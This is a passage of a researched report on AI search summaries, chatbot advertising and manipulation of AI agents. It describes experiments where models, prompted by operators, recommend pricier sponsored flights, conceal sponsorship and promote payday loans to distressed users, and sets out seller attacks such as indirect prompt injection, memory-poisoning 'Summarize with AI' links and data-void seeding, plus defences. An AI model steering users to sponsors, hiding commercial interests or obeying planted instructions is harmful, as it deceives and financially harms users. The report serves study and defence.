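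Misattribution means crediting a statement to the wrong source. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini credited its answer to a Radio France programme but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, and the video contained none of the information. It also changed the wording of a quotation.

A summary can change the tone of its source. In the same answer, Gemini repeated a lewd joke from the satirical Radio France programme as though it were serious evidence. The wording was close to the original, but a reader would not know that it came from a comedian. The EBU and BBC point out that such answers can also damage the broadcaster's reputation.

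AI summaries can overgeneralise by presenting a statement that is true in some cases as a general rule. Full Fact found that several chatbots described rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. Someone in Scotland could follow a link to an official page, find the rule there and still be misled, because the page was about England.

Omission is harder to detect, because every sentence in the summary may be accurate. *The Rise of AI Search* describes a Google search for "beneficial effects of nicotine" that returned a list including better mood and concentration. The list answered the question, but a doctor asked the same question would probably also have mentioned addiction.

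A summary shows false balance when it gives two sides similar weight even though the evidence strongly favours one. Suppose 38 of a hotel's 40 reviewers call it quiet and two call it noisy. A summary saying that guests disagree about the noise would pass a claim-by-claim check, because it is literally true.

### Whose views drop out of a summary?

Summaries of opinions are especially prone to omission and false balance because no single page contains the right answer. Someone reading a summary of guest reviews wants to know what most guests thought, and perhaps what a few guests with similar needs thought.

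Aral and colleagues measured something related, which they call response variety. They turned each sentence of an overview, and each text extract on the first page of ordinary results, into numbers, as retrieval systems do to match texts by meaning. They then calculated the average difference in meaning between all pairs of sentences or extracts, a and b:

variety = average of [1 − cos(a, b)]

The cosine, cos(a, b), is 1 when two texts have the same meaning by this measure, so a set of identical sentences has a variety of 0. Overviews had less variety than ordinary results on every topic. They still did after the researchers had a model rewrite both kinds of text in a similar style, so their uniform prose was not the cause.

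A summary can have less variety without losing anything useful. Sentences written to answer one question will resemble each other more than extracts from ten unrelated pages do, and some of the variety in ordinary results comes from pages that don't answer the question. The measure also can't show which views were left out or who held them.

Suppose that 24 of a hotel's 40 reviewers praise its location, ten complain about noise and six say they could not manage the stairs. A summary with room for two points will probably mention the location and the noise and omit the stairs because the fewest reviewers mentioned them, even if the model has no bias against those reviewers. Those six reviews matter more than the other 34 to a traveller who uses a wheelchair.

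A fair test would compare how many reviews raise each point with how often the summaries mention it. To separate bias from lack of space, it would also need to compare equally common points. If six guests complained about the stairs and six about the breakfast, but the summaries usually mentioned only the breakfast, lack of space could not explain the difference.

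## Do agents steer users towards sponsors when the operator asks?

In laboratory tests, most models recommend a sponsor's more expensive product at least sometimes when the system prompt mildly encourages them to. Nobody has documented such an instruction in a major commercial assistant. But these assistants now carry ads, and how much the ads can affect a user's choice depends on where the sponsor enters the process.

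### Three ways to include a sponsor

Suppose a Lisbon hotel pays the booking site for promotion. The site could leave the agent's answer unchanged and show a labelled advert below it. It could put the hotel's card first without changing what the agent writes. Or it could instruct the model to recommend the hotel, so that the traveller receives the sponsor's message as the agent's own advice.

Users can ignore a labelled advert fairly easily, but a paid first place in a ranking is harder to spot if the site doesn't label it. The practice is older than LLMs. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission against the comparison site LendEDU, over a ranking that looked objective but depended on payment.

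A model that argues for the sponsor can choose which facts about each hotel to mention and tailor its reasons to what the traveller has told it. Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested this kind of promotion on people choosing a book. The experiments below test the models rather than people.

### How ChatGPT's advertising works

OpenAI says ChatGPT uses the first arrangement. In January 2026, the company announced that it would test adverts at the bottom of answers for American users of the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said in its launch post that adverts do not influence answers, and that they are labelled and visually separated from them. Users can avoid adverts by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages a day.

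EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ChatGPT uses one system to write answers and another to select adverts. The advert system turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, much as retrieval systems do, and looks for matching adverts. A language model trained for the task then interprets the conversation and nominates candidate adverts. Depending on the country and the user's settings, the system may also draw on the user's wider use of ChatGPT.

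Advertisers bid for places. In a test that groups several advertisers in one block, OpenAI sets prices through a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays just above the next bid, according to The Keyword. The advert most relevant to the chat appears first. Agencies can manage budgets and bids for their clients, but OpenAI says only its own system selects which adverts to show.

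The advert depends on the conversation but should not affect the answer. This separation also prevents a fault in the advertising system from delaying the reply.

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after launch. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the adverts were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, including subscribers who see no adverts.

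OpenAI is also testing something closer to the third arrangement. Its Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026, let a user who clicks an advert talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. The test covers some American advertisers. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* that OpenAI labels the chat as advertising and keeps it separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's earlier conversation. Talking to such an agent is like asking a hotel's sales staff about the hotel. This is reasonable as long as users remember that the agent represents the advertiser, which may get harder as the chat goes on.

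### What Google, Amazon and Anthropic say

Google's position on adverts differs between its products. Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for adverts in the Gemini app, according to Fortune. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) note in *Just Ask for a Table* that in search, Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December. Xu and colleagues found no adverts inside overviews in spring 2026, but their sample contained few shopping searches.

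Google's founders argued in a 1998 paper that search engines funded by adverts would be biased towards the advertisers. Search Engine World's *OpenAI Starts Showing Ads in ChatGPT, a New Frontier for Paid Search* quotes the paper.

Amazon runs both the shop and the assistant, so its interests can conflict with the shopper's even without an outside advertiser. Wu and colleagues group Amazon's assistant with those of Expedia and Booking.com, all of which must both satisfy users and make money for their companies.

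Anthropic has publicised its choice to stay free of adverts, according to Search Engine World. That choice covers Anthropic's own products, but other companies build products on its models. Amazon's shopping assistant, for example, runs partly on Claude, and Amazon writes the assistant's instructions.

### A mild instruction to favour sponsors

Wu and colleagues began with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which a helpful speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives as much information as the listener needs. They listed seven situations in which serving a sponsor could break these rules, and tested 23 models from seven families, including GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok.

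In the main experiment, the model worked for a flight-booking site that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour these airlines but did not require it to. The user asked for help with a flight, and the model had two options. According to Maier and colleagues, who reused the prompts, the trip was to Mumbai, and the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, while the other cost $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule. The researchers picked the sponsors at random in each trial, so a preference for particular airlines could not explain the overall result. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

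Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Rewording the instruction in two ways made no significant difference.

The researchers also gave each user a background, such as an occupation, that suggested wealth or hardship. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of the apparently wealthy users and 49% of the apparently poor ones. Gemini 3 Pro recommended it to 74% of the wealthy users, but the paper gives two conflicting figures for the poor ones, 27% and 0%. When the models reasoned before answering, the average rate rose by 17.5 points for wealthy users and fell by 9 points for poor ones, though the fall was within the margin of error.

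### Does the model weigh the company's profit?

To separate the user's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues varied the user's wealth and the site's commission, then fitted this equation to the models' choices:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (c_n − c_s) / w + γ × r × c_s

The log-odds is the logarithm of the chance that the model recommends the sponsored flight divided by the chance that it doesn't. The prices of the sponsored and cheaper flights are c_s and c_n, w is the user's wealth and r is the commission rate. The model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor is α, and β and γ measure how strongly it responds to the cost to the user and the company's commission.

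Suppose the sponsored flight costs $1,200 and the other costs $600. For a user with $400, the middle fraction is −600/400, or −1.5. For a user with $200,000, it is −0.003. If a model has a high β, the extra cost will therefore make it recommend the sponsored flight much less often to the first user, but will barely affect its recommendations to the second.

Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. Maier and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated this test on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate of sponsored recommendations from 10–15% to about 90%, whereas raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed it by only a few percentage points. The model apparently favoured the sponsor because the prompt suggested it, not to maximise the site's income.

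The models still recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 21% of the time when users could afford only the cheaper one, and 32% of the time when users could afford neither. With reasoning on, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the sponsored flight to 93% of the poor users who could afford neither.

The difference between rich and poor users may partly reflect an assumption about wealthy users' tastes, rather than the sponsorship instruction. View from the Wing, a travel blog, objects that Wu and colleagues treat the lowest price as the user's only interest, although a wealthy traveller may gladly pay more for a better airline. Neither paper's main comparison rules this out, because neither includes the same two flights without a sponsorship instruction. This explanation is less plausible for users who could not pay for either flight.

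### When the operator assigns a side

An operator can also tell the model directly whose interests to serve. Wu and colleagues added instructions to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models moved in the intended direction, though many still sometimes recommended the sponsor when told to serve only the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, however, recommended the sponsor more often under nearly every version of the instruction, and often did so more than 90% of the time even when told to consider only the customer. Claude 4.5 Opus, without extended thinking, recommended the sponsor less often whichever side it was told to take.

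Maier and colleagues tried the same instructions on GPT-4o. The customer-only version reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the company-only version left them almost unchanged at 47%. Wadi and Ma, whom *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites, use the term "role-induced sponsorship bias" for a bias that comes from a model's assigned role. An operator that relies on an instruction to put customers first would need to test it on its own model, because the same instruction can help with one model and backfire with another.

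### What the models left out

In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Every model brought up the sponsored alternative in at least some trials. GPT-5.1 did so in 88% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in all of them.

The sponsored flight was much more expensive than the requested one, although mentioning an alternative can help a user. The models stated nothing false about price, duration or stopovers, but some described the sponsored flight more favourably than the requested one. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 96% of the replies that mentioned the sponsored flight, and Qwen-3 Next in 66%. Because the sponsors were chosen at random, even-handed descriptions should favour the sponsored flight at most half the time, and less often given its higher price.

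The table compares five models' results, averaged across user types and reasoning settings. The first column of figures comes from the main experiment. The other two come from the second experiment and cover only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Left out the price | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 0% | 37% |
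| Qwen-3 Next | 70% | 24% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 3% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 0% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 0% | 98% |

The model that recommended the sponsor least was the least likely to disclose the sponsorship, and the one that recommended it most was the most likely to. A single score for how well a model treats users would hide this. Across all models, 65% of these replies did not disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues point out that this could break American rules on deceptive advertising.

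View from the Wing observes that users had not asked about sponsors. But users who don't know that sponsors exist have no reason to ask, so disclosing them only on request would protect very few people.

### Asking for a comparison table

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They ran each experiment 100 times per model. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4 Mini to 81% for Qwen3.5 9B. All ten recommended it more often to users who seemed wealthy, which supports Wu and colleagues' finding from other models.

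The exact rate is uncertain, because it rose to 71% when a different model graded the same replies. Maier and colleagues also highlight that their value of α for GPT-3.5 closely matches the original, at 0.81 against 0.86. This means little, because they entered wealth into their equation in a different form, which changes what α measures.

To test what users could do for themselves, they then added one of four short requests to the user's message and left the operator's instruction in place.

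| Request added by the user | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

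The last request nearly eliminated sponsored recommendations, whichever model graded the replies. However, the table may have contributed little to this result. The request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone reduced the rate to 2.4% in the open models. To measure the table's effect, researchers would have to ask for a table without telling the model how to choose a flight.

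The task was also unusually easy to fix, because there were only two flights, their schedules were similar, and both appeared in the same message as the request. On a real booking site, the agent may remove the best option before it draws up the table. A table would show quiet, location and price side by side, but a traveller who cares about all three would still have to weigh them.

Still, the request takes a user almost no effort, and stating a clear rule for the choice seems to work well. Changing the agent's role works less well. Two of the smaller open models still recommended the sponsor more than 40% of the time when asked to act as an independent adviser. Maier and colleagues think that some models treat the new role as play-acting and keep following the operator's instructions.

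### Payday loans

The third experiment tested whether models would promote a product likely to harm the user. A user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the system prompt told the model to promote certain payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Payday loans are small, short-term and very expensive, and people who can't repay one often have to borrow again.

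In this condition, the models had a good reason to leave the lenders out. Claude 4.5 Opus left them out in at least 99% of trials, but every other model that Wu and colleagues tested on this task promoted the loans at least 60% of the time. In Maier and colleagues' replication, the ten open models promoted the loans in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200.

The replication counted a reply as promoting the loans if it named a lender or used a phrase such as "payday loan", so the count could include warnings. The researchers inspected 30 replies and estimated that this kind of error was below 2%, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate several times that. Even if a tenth of the counted replies were errors, most replies would still have promoted the loans.

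Wu and colleagues also had models answer a mathematics question while a system prompt encouraged them to promote study services. All the models tried to solve the problem. GPT-5.1 never mentioned a sponsor in this test but promoted payday lenders in 71% of trials in another, so a model that avoids unnecessary adverts may still promote dangerous services.

Asking for a comparison table would not help a user in financial distress much. Maier and colleagues tested their four requests only on flights, and they point out that such a user is in no position to shop around. The user may not know what to compare, either. A neutral table of five payday lenders would show which loan is cheapest but leave out the option of asking a creditor for more time.

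Claude's results suggest that a model can learn to refuse. Operators can also turn away harmful advertisers or keep adverts out of some conversations, although Maier and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only control left. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI uses guardrails meant to keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable and sensitive conversations. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a model could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. A separate advertising system at least lets the operator check for sensitive topics, whereas a sponsor's name in the system prompt is included in every conversation.

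### Do assistants favour their operator's own products?

An operator may gain more from promoting its own products than an advertiser's. Google owns YouTube, for example, and Amazon sells goods under its own brands. There is little sound evidence on whether their assistants favour these products. The closest finding so far is that GPT-4o Mini ranks news outlets with OpenAI partnerships higher, but those outlets are not OpenAI's own products.

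A good test of whether Gemini favours Google products would give Gemini and its competitors the same equally good items and compare how often each model chose the Google one. Counting how often Gemini recommends Google products would not be enough, because many of them are popular for good reasons. To use invented figures, if all the models chose the Google item 60% of the time, the cause would probably be its reputation. If Gemini chose it 75% of the time and the others 60%, the extra 15 percentage points would need an explanation. Żatuchin's test of whether models favour their own writing used similar reasoning.

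### From test prompts to real products

As View from the Wing points out, these experiments don't show that ChatGPT or Gemini steers its users. The researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves, and most of the models they tested are old by late 2026. View from the Wing also argues that the experiments show only that models follow instructions, which it says is usually a good thing. This is only partly right. GPT-5.1 often recommended the sponsor when told to serve only the customer, and most models promoted payday loans even though they were told to do so only for the user's benefit.

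In the experiments, one suggestion in the operator's system prompt was enough to make most models steer users towards sponsors, and users could not have seen it. Without such an instruction, agents may favour sponsored products less, since a "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop.

OpenAI has reportedly at least considered giving sponsors a place in ChatGPT's answers. According to the anonymous site chatgptads-info.pages.dev, The Information described internal mock-ups in December 2025 that suggested ChatGPT could prioritise sponsored content. OpenAI denied that the mock-ups reflected its plans for the product. Mock-ups are weak evidence of what a company will do, and ChatGPT's adverts have since appeared below the answers.

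Publishing the system prompt would reveal the kind of instruction that Wu and colleagues tested, but a model could also learn to favour advertisers without any written instruction if the company's training rewarded answers that led to more advertising revenue. Ordinary quality tests might not detect the change. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), prompting a chatbot to include adverts in its answers lowered its scores on some standard tests by only about 2%.

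The gradual expansion of ChatGPT's adverts offers one way to look for an effect from outside. Researchers could ask the same shopping questions before and after adverts arrive in a country, and compare the results with a country that still has none:

effect = (change where adverts began) − (change where they did not)

If advertisers' share of recommendations rose from 20% to 26% in the first country and from 20% to 22% in the second (invented figures), the estimated effect would be 4 percentage points. This comparison could detect an instruction that applies only where adverts run, but it would miss a bias from training if both countries use the same model, because the change would appear in both.

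Researchers could look for that kind of bias by checking whether ChatGPT recommends individual companies more often after they start to advertise. They would need to compare these companies with similar ones that did not advertise, because companies often launch products and attract news coverage around the time they buy adverts. OpenAI could run a cleaner test by choosing some advertisers at random, withholding their data from everything that affects ChatGPT's answers, and checking whether ChatGPT recommends them less often than other advertisers.

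## Can sellers and publishers manipulate what an agent selects?

Sellers and publishers write much of the text that an agent reads, so they can influence its choices even though they can't change the operator's system prompt. They can do this through their own pages, other websites and the tools that the agent calls. In tests, rewriting a page to suit language models has had small and unreliable effects. Hidden instructions have had larger effects, as have false claims on topics that few other pages cover.

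### Rewriting pages for language models

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing a page so that AI-written answers use or cite it more. The term comes from a paper that Aggarwal and colleagues released in November 2023. Martinez (2026) examines that paper's results in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies.

Aggarwal and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each query and rewrote one of the five pages in nine ways. They measured the share of words in GPT-3.5's answer that came from that page, giving less weight to words later in the answer. The average share was 19.3% before rewriting, 25.2% with added statistics and 27.2% with added quotations. Repeating the query's keywords, an old trick for conventional search engines, reduced it to 17.7%.

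The rise from 19.3% to 27.2% is a relative gain of about 41%, and Martinez complains that marketers present it as a general promise of success in ChatGPT. The model was given the rewritten page, so the experiment tested only how the changes affected the written answer, not whether a search would find the page. It also did not strictly require the added statistics to be true.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, found much weaker effects. They tested nine kinds of rewriting on six types of content, three for product recommendations and three for answers to questions, and measured how much earlier the model cited the rewritten page. Only three of the 54 combinations produced a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o Mini, all for products, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

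The most effective method was to put a short summary for the model at the top of the page. This moved retail listings up by an average of 0.36 places, although 61% did not move and 13% dropped. Moving a listing to the top of the model's input without changing its text raised it by 2.77 places. Conventional search optimisation, which aims for a high position in the search results, therefore still matters more than rewriting for the model. Puerto and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with the first paper to the measure used, since a page can supply more of an answer's words without being cited earlier.

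Rewriting can also make a page harder to find. Martinez splits the chance of a citation into three parts:

chance of citation = P(agent searches) × P(search retrieves the page) × P(agent cites the page once retrieved)

Suppose an agent always searches, and rewriting a page raises its chance of being selected once retrieved from 30% to 36% but lowers its chance of being retrieved from 20% to 16% (invented figures). Its overall chance of being selected falls from 6.0% to 5.8%. A similar effect appeared in SAGEO Arena, a test that includes the search step and uses 171,003 documents. According to Martinez, rewriting the main text made pages about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 results and reduced final citations by 6%.

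Newer methods learn which features a model favours instead of following fixed recipes. One such method, AutoGEO, from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), also checks whether the answers stay good. Martinez puts its average gain at 36%, but again only for pages the system had already retrieved.

Evidence from live websites is scarce. Martinez describes a study of one site whose visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after its owners optimised some pages. Visits to the other pages rose 3.5-fold anyway, because ChatGPT was growing. After adjusting for this growth, the study estimated that optimisation increased visits 1.8-fold, but a stricter check could not rule out chance.

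### When competitors do the same

Most tests change one page but not its competitors. Puerto and colleagues also increased the number of rewritten listings from one in ten to all ten, and the average gain for the rewritten listings fell steadily towards zero. The result for all ten mostly follows from how ranking works, because ten listings cannot all move up. But the steady fall means that the benefit goes mainly to early adopters, who lose it as others copy them.

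*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) responds to this problem with a method that chooses a combination of rewrites to suit the competing pages. A seller might gain a temporary advantage from it, but the number of places in the answer stays the same. If every seller pays for such a service, most will be roughly as likely to be selected as they were before. Users benefit only if the rewritten listings are more informative.

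### Instructions hidden in content

A language model receives its instructions and the retrieved pages as text, so it can follow a sentence on a page as if it were one of those instructions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It takes effect after retrieval, when the model filters, ranks or describes the items.

Martinez considers work by Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr the strongest published demonstration of such manipulation on commercial systems. By manipulating pages, they raised a system's recommendation rate for an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages, and the systems they tested have since changed. The researchers also found a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by attacking but all do worse if everyone attacks.

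Companies have tried a related method on real users. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the user's assistant with a prewritten request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this instruction, it can affect the user's later conversations.

Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in 60 days of links from email traffic. The companies were all real businesses, in fields that included health and finance, and one sold security products. The count includes attempts whether or not they worked. Microsoft reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some of the attempts no longer work on its own assistant, Copilot.

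Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Google has searched for hidden instructions on the public web, using a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages a month that excludes social media. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but most seemed to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, according to the Google post quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. There is little sign so far of sophisticated attacks on a large scale.

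### Imitating a trusted source

A seller can also imitate a site that the agent already favours, which affects filtering and ranking. The closest measurement is Song and colleagues' test, in which swapping the web addresses of real shops changed which products the agents chose. It shows how much a perfect imitation could gain, but not how often an agent would mistake an imperfect one for the real site. That rate probably varies by source, because models recognise some sources better than others.

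One of the requests Microsoft found promoted a web address easily confused with a well-known site's. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a site may trust the comments and forum posts on it. A seller could then benefit from the site's reputation by posting there.

### Filling gaps with false claims

False claims are most likely to succeed where few reliable pages cover a topic, which researchers call a data void. A planted page influences the agent at the retrieval step, because the search finds little else. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues tested this on the live web in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They invented 56 harmless stories, such as one about "algorithmic sanctuary zones" in smart offices, and published one page about each. After 25 days, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every story in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical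 tone.

The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always as a citation. The result depended heavily on the site that hosted the page:

| Model | Established site | New site, submitted to Google | New site, not submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 38% | 43% | 0% |
| Sonar Pro | 52% | 30% | 0% |

Stories linked to a recent event succeeded most often, and questions that assumed a conspiracy succeeded least often. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) features such as statistics and citations had no detectable effect. The study could rule out a doubling of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect.

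Only 27% of the answers that cited or used a planted page included a warning. Asking sceptical questions did little to keep the page out of answers. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that could be due to chance. However, warnings were more common with sceptical questions, at 41% against 16% with neutral ones.

The 31% applies only to people who already use the planted terms, perhaps because they saw them in a forum. A parent who asks which supplements are safe for children would be much less likely to reach a page about one invented supplement. However, Guerra and colleagues used only one page per story. Several sites with the same claim might succeed more often, because Schuster and colleagues found that models can change their answers when a less credible source repeats itself.

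Manipulating what an agent selects can be easy. According to The Verge Today's *Google ai search spam policy*, a BBC reporter manipulated Google's AI results into ranking him as the best tech journalist at eating hot dogs, a claim that few other pages would have contradicted.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of mass seeding is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in February 2024. It covers 49 countries through about 150 web domains and published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to NewsGuard's audit in the AI Incident Database. The sites mostly copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation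 floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Critics call this tactic "LLM grooming". It could work through a chatbot's training data or through the pages the chatbot finds when it searches.

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of only 5% a month later. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions and collected 416 answers. Only 8% of the answers cited a Pravda site, and most of those treated the claim as unverified or false.

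Alyukov and colleagues argue that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. But their own study was small and used only English. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, well above the average. Neither team's results show how often ordinary users see such claims, because both deliberately asked about known falsehoods.

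The chatbots may also have improved. Seven of the ten chatbots that NewsGuard tested had repeated a false story that Ukraine's president had banned Donald Trump's social network, according to the AI Incident Database. When a writer for the University of Technology Sydney asked about the story again that November, ChatGPT and Copilot both said it was false, though the writer describes this test as anecdotal (UTS, 2025).

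The two sides also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues found that almost all citations of Pravda sites came in response to narrow questions that mainstream media had not covered, and concluded that the main problem is data voids, not grooming. But the two explanations are compatible. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes how a story can saturate fringe sites until AI systems pick it up. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many of these voids, so its owners don't need to influence the training data to reach some users.

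### Tools that attract agents and carry adverts

Agents choose outside tools partly by their names and descriptions, so a tool's owner can word these to attract agents before they have retrieved any items. In experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, manipulation made an agent select some plugins up to 7.2 times as often. Once an agent calls a tool, the owner controls what the tool returns, which can include adverts.

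*Ads for Agents* measured how common such adverts were in November 2026 on servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools. The researchers contacted 332,130 server addresses, and 101,363 responded without a login. They then sent test queries to tools that appeared to only read data, and used language models to check the results for adverts.

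Researchers found evidence of advertising on 579 servers (0.57%), 226 of which returned adverts during the test. Only 52 of the 122,656 tool packages that users can install on their own computers carried adverts. Advertising in tools is still rare, although the researchers identified 173 advertising networks for agents. The true number of servers with adverts is probably higher, because almost 160,000 addresses required a login.

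The servers' owners had inserted at least 54% of the adverts. Most of these were affiliate links, which pay the owner a commission if someone buys. An affiliate link gives the owner a reason to favour products that earn a commission, but it does not necessarily distort the selection, since the tool might have returned the same product anyway. On nine servers, the owners had added sponsored items, which can directly change what the agent receives and in what order.

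The adverts also changed with the request. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of adverts, repeating a query gave an overlap of 0.94. The overlap fell by about 0.4 when the researchers changed the topic, and by about as much when they kept the topic but changed what the user wanted, for example by adding an intention to buy.

Only 9.3% of the adverts had an explicit "sponsored" label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. The model receives even a clear label only as text and may leave it out of its answer. The study did not test how often this happens. The researchers propose giving each paid item a standard label that the user's app would display regardless of what the model writes. This would help when tool owners are honest, but someone would still have to check for owners who omit the label.

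### Defences and their limits

Operators can separate data from instructions by marking retrieved text as material for the model to read but not follow. Microsoft does this in Copilot, and also filters known attacks and lets users see and delete what the assistant remembers. These measures do not protect against false claims in ordinary prose, and Guerra and colleagues' pages contained no hidden instructions. Filters can also block harmless pages. When Google scanned the web, it found that many apparent attacks were research papers, educational posts and security articles about such attacks.

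Provenance checks screen pages by their source. For example, the developers of a European language model excluded the Pravda network's sites from its training data (*TildeOpen LLM*, 2026). This blocks known offenders, but the same claims can return through other sites. A search system can also favour established sites, which would keep out the cheapest attacks. None of Guerra and colleagues' pages on new, unsubmitted sites appeared in an answer. However, an attacker can buy an old site, and an honest new publisher would face the same barrier.

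Another defence is to look for agreement between independent sources. Martinez describes GRADA, a method that reorders retrieved documents by how they relate to each other and reduces the success of some attacks by up to about 80%. GRADA needs other documents for comparison, which are missing in a data void. Seeding can also create false agreement. If four of five retrieved pages copy the same Pravda article, the agent should count them as one source, but it may not detect the copying.

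An agent can at least warn the user when only one source supports a claim. Guerra and colleagues recommend such warnings but caution against dismissing new or minority views that few pages cover. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill gaps in coverage before others do.

Search companies can also punish manipulation. On 15 May 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, and its definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" (PPC Land, *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, 2026). The clarification added no new rules and does not bind other companies' agents. Martinez warns that strict filters may penalise small businesses that describe their products honestly, while lax filters favour whoever can produce the most pages.

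### Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

Sellers can influence what an agent selects by changing their descriptions, but the wording alone doesn't show whether a change is legitimate. For example, an agent looking for a quiet place to stay in Lisbon may miss a guesthouse on a quiet back street because its description doesn't mention the quiet. If the owner adds that fact, the agent can find the guesthouse and the traveller gets a better choice, though competitors may lose out. This is called generative engine optimisation. A hotel above a nightclub could add the same sentence, but it would be deceiving both the agent and the traveller.

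Martinez proposes four tests: the facts must remain true; any statistics, reviews and references must be verifiable; the page must inform its readers without giving the model hidden commands; and the seller must disclose its commercial interest and represent competitors fairly. A company that secretly tells an assistant to remember it as a trusted source fails the third test, even if its products are excellent. A hotel that publishes a list of "the best hotels in Lisbon" with itself at the top fails the fourth test unless it says who wrote the list.

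Some cases are less clear. The summary that worked best in Puerto and colleagues' tests is written for the model, but it describes the product and contains no instructions. It seems acceptable if it is accurate and people can see it too. Another unclear case would be if the guesthouse mentioned the quiet but left out the steep stairs. Each statement would be true, and advertisers have always chosen what to emphasise.

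People reading an advert know that the seller wrote it, but they may not know that a claim came from the seller when an agent repeats it as its own advice. The operator can prevent this by having the agent attribute the claim. For example, "The owner describes the street as quiet" is more useful to a traveller than "The street is quiet".

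## How much do these interfaces change what people believe, buy and visit?

Operators, sponsors and sellers can all influence what an agent shows, but this matters only if people act on it. In experiments, an agent that argued for certain products changed the choices of about a third of people, and AI summaries sharply reduced visits to other websites. The effect on opinions ranged from almost nothing to 21 percentage points, depending on how the AI tried to persuade people.

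### Choosing a book with an agent's help

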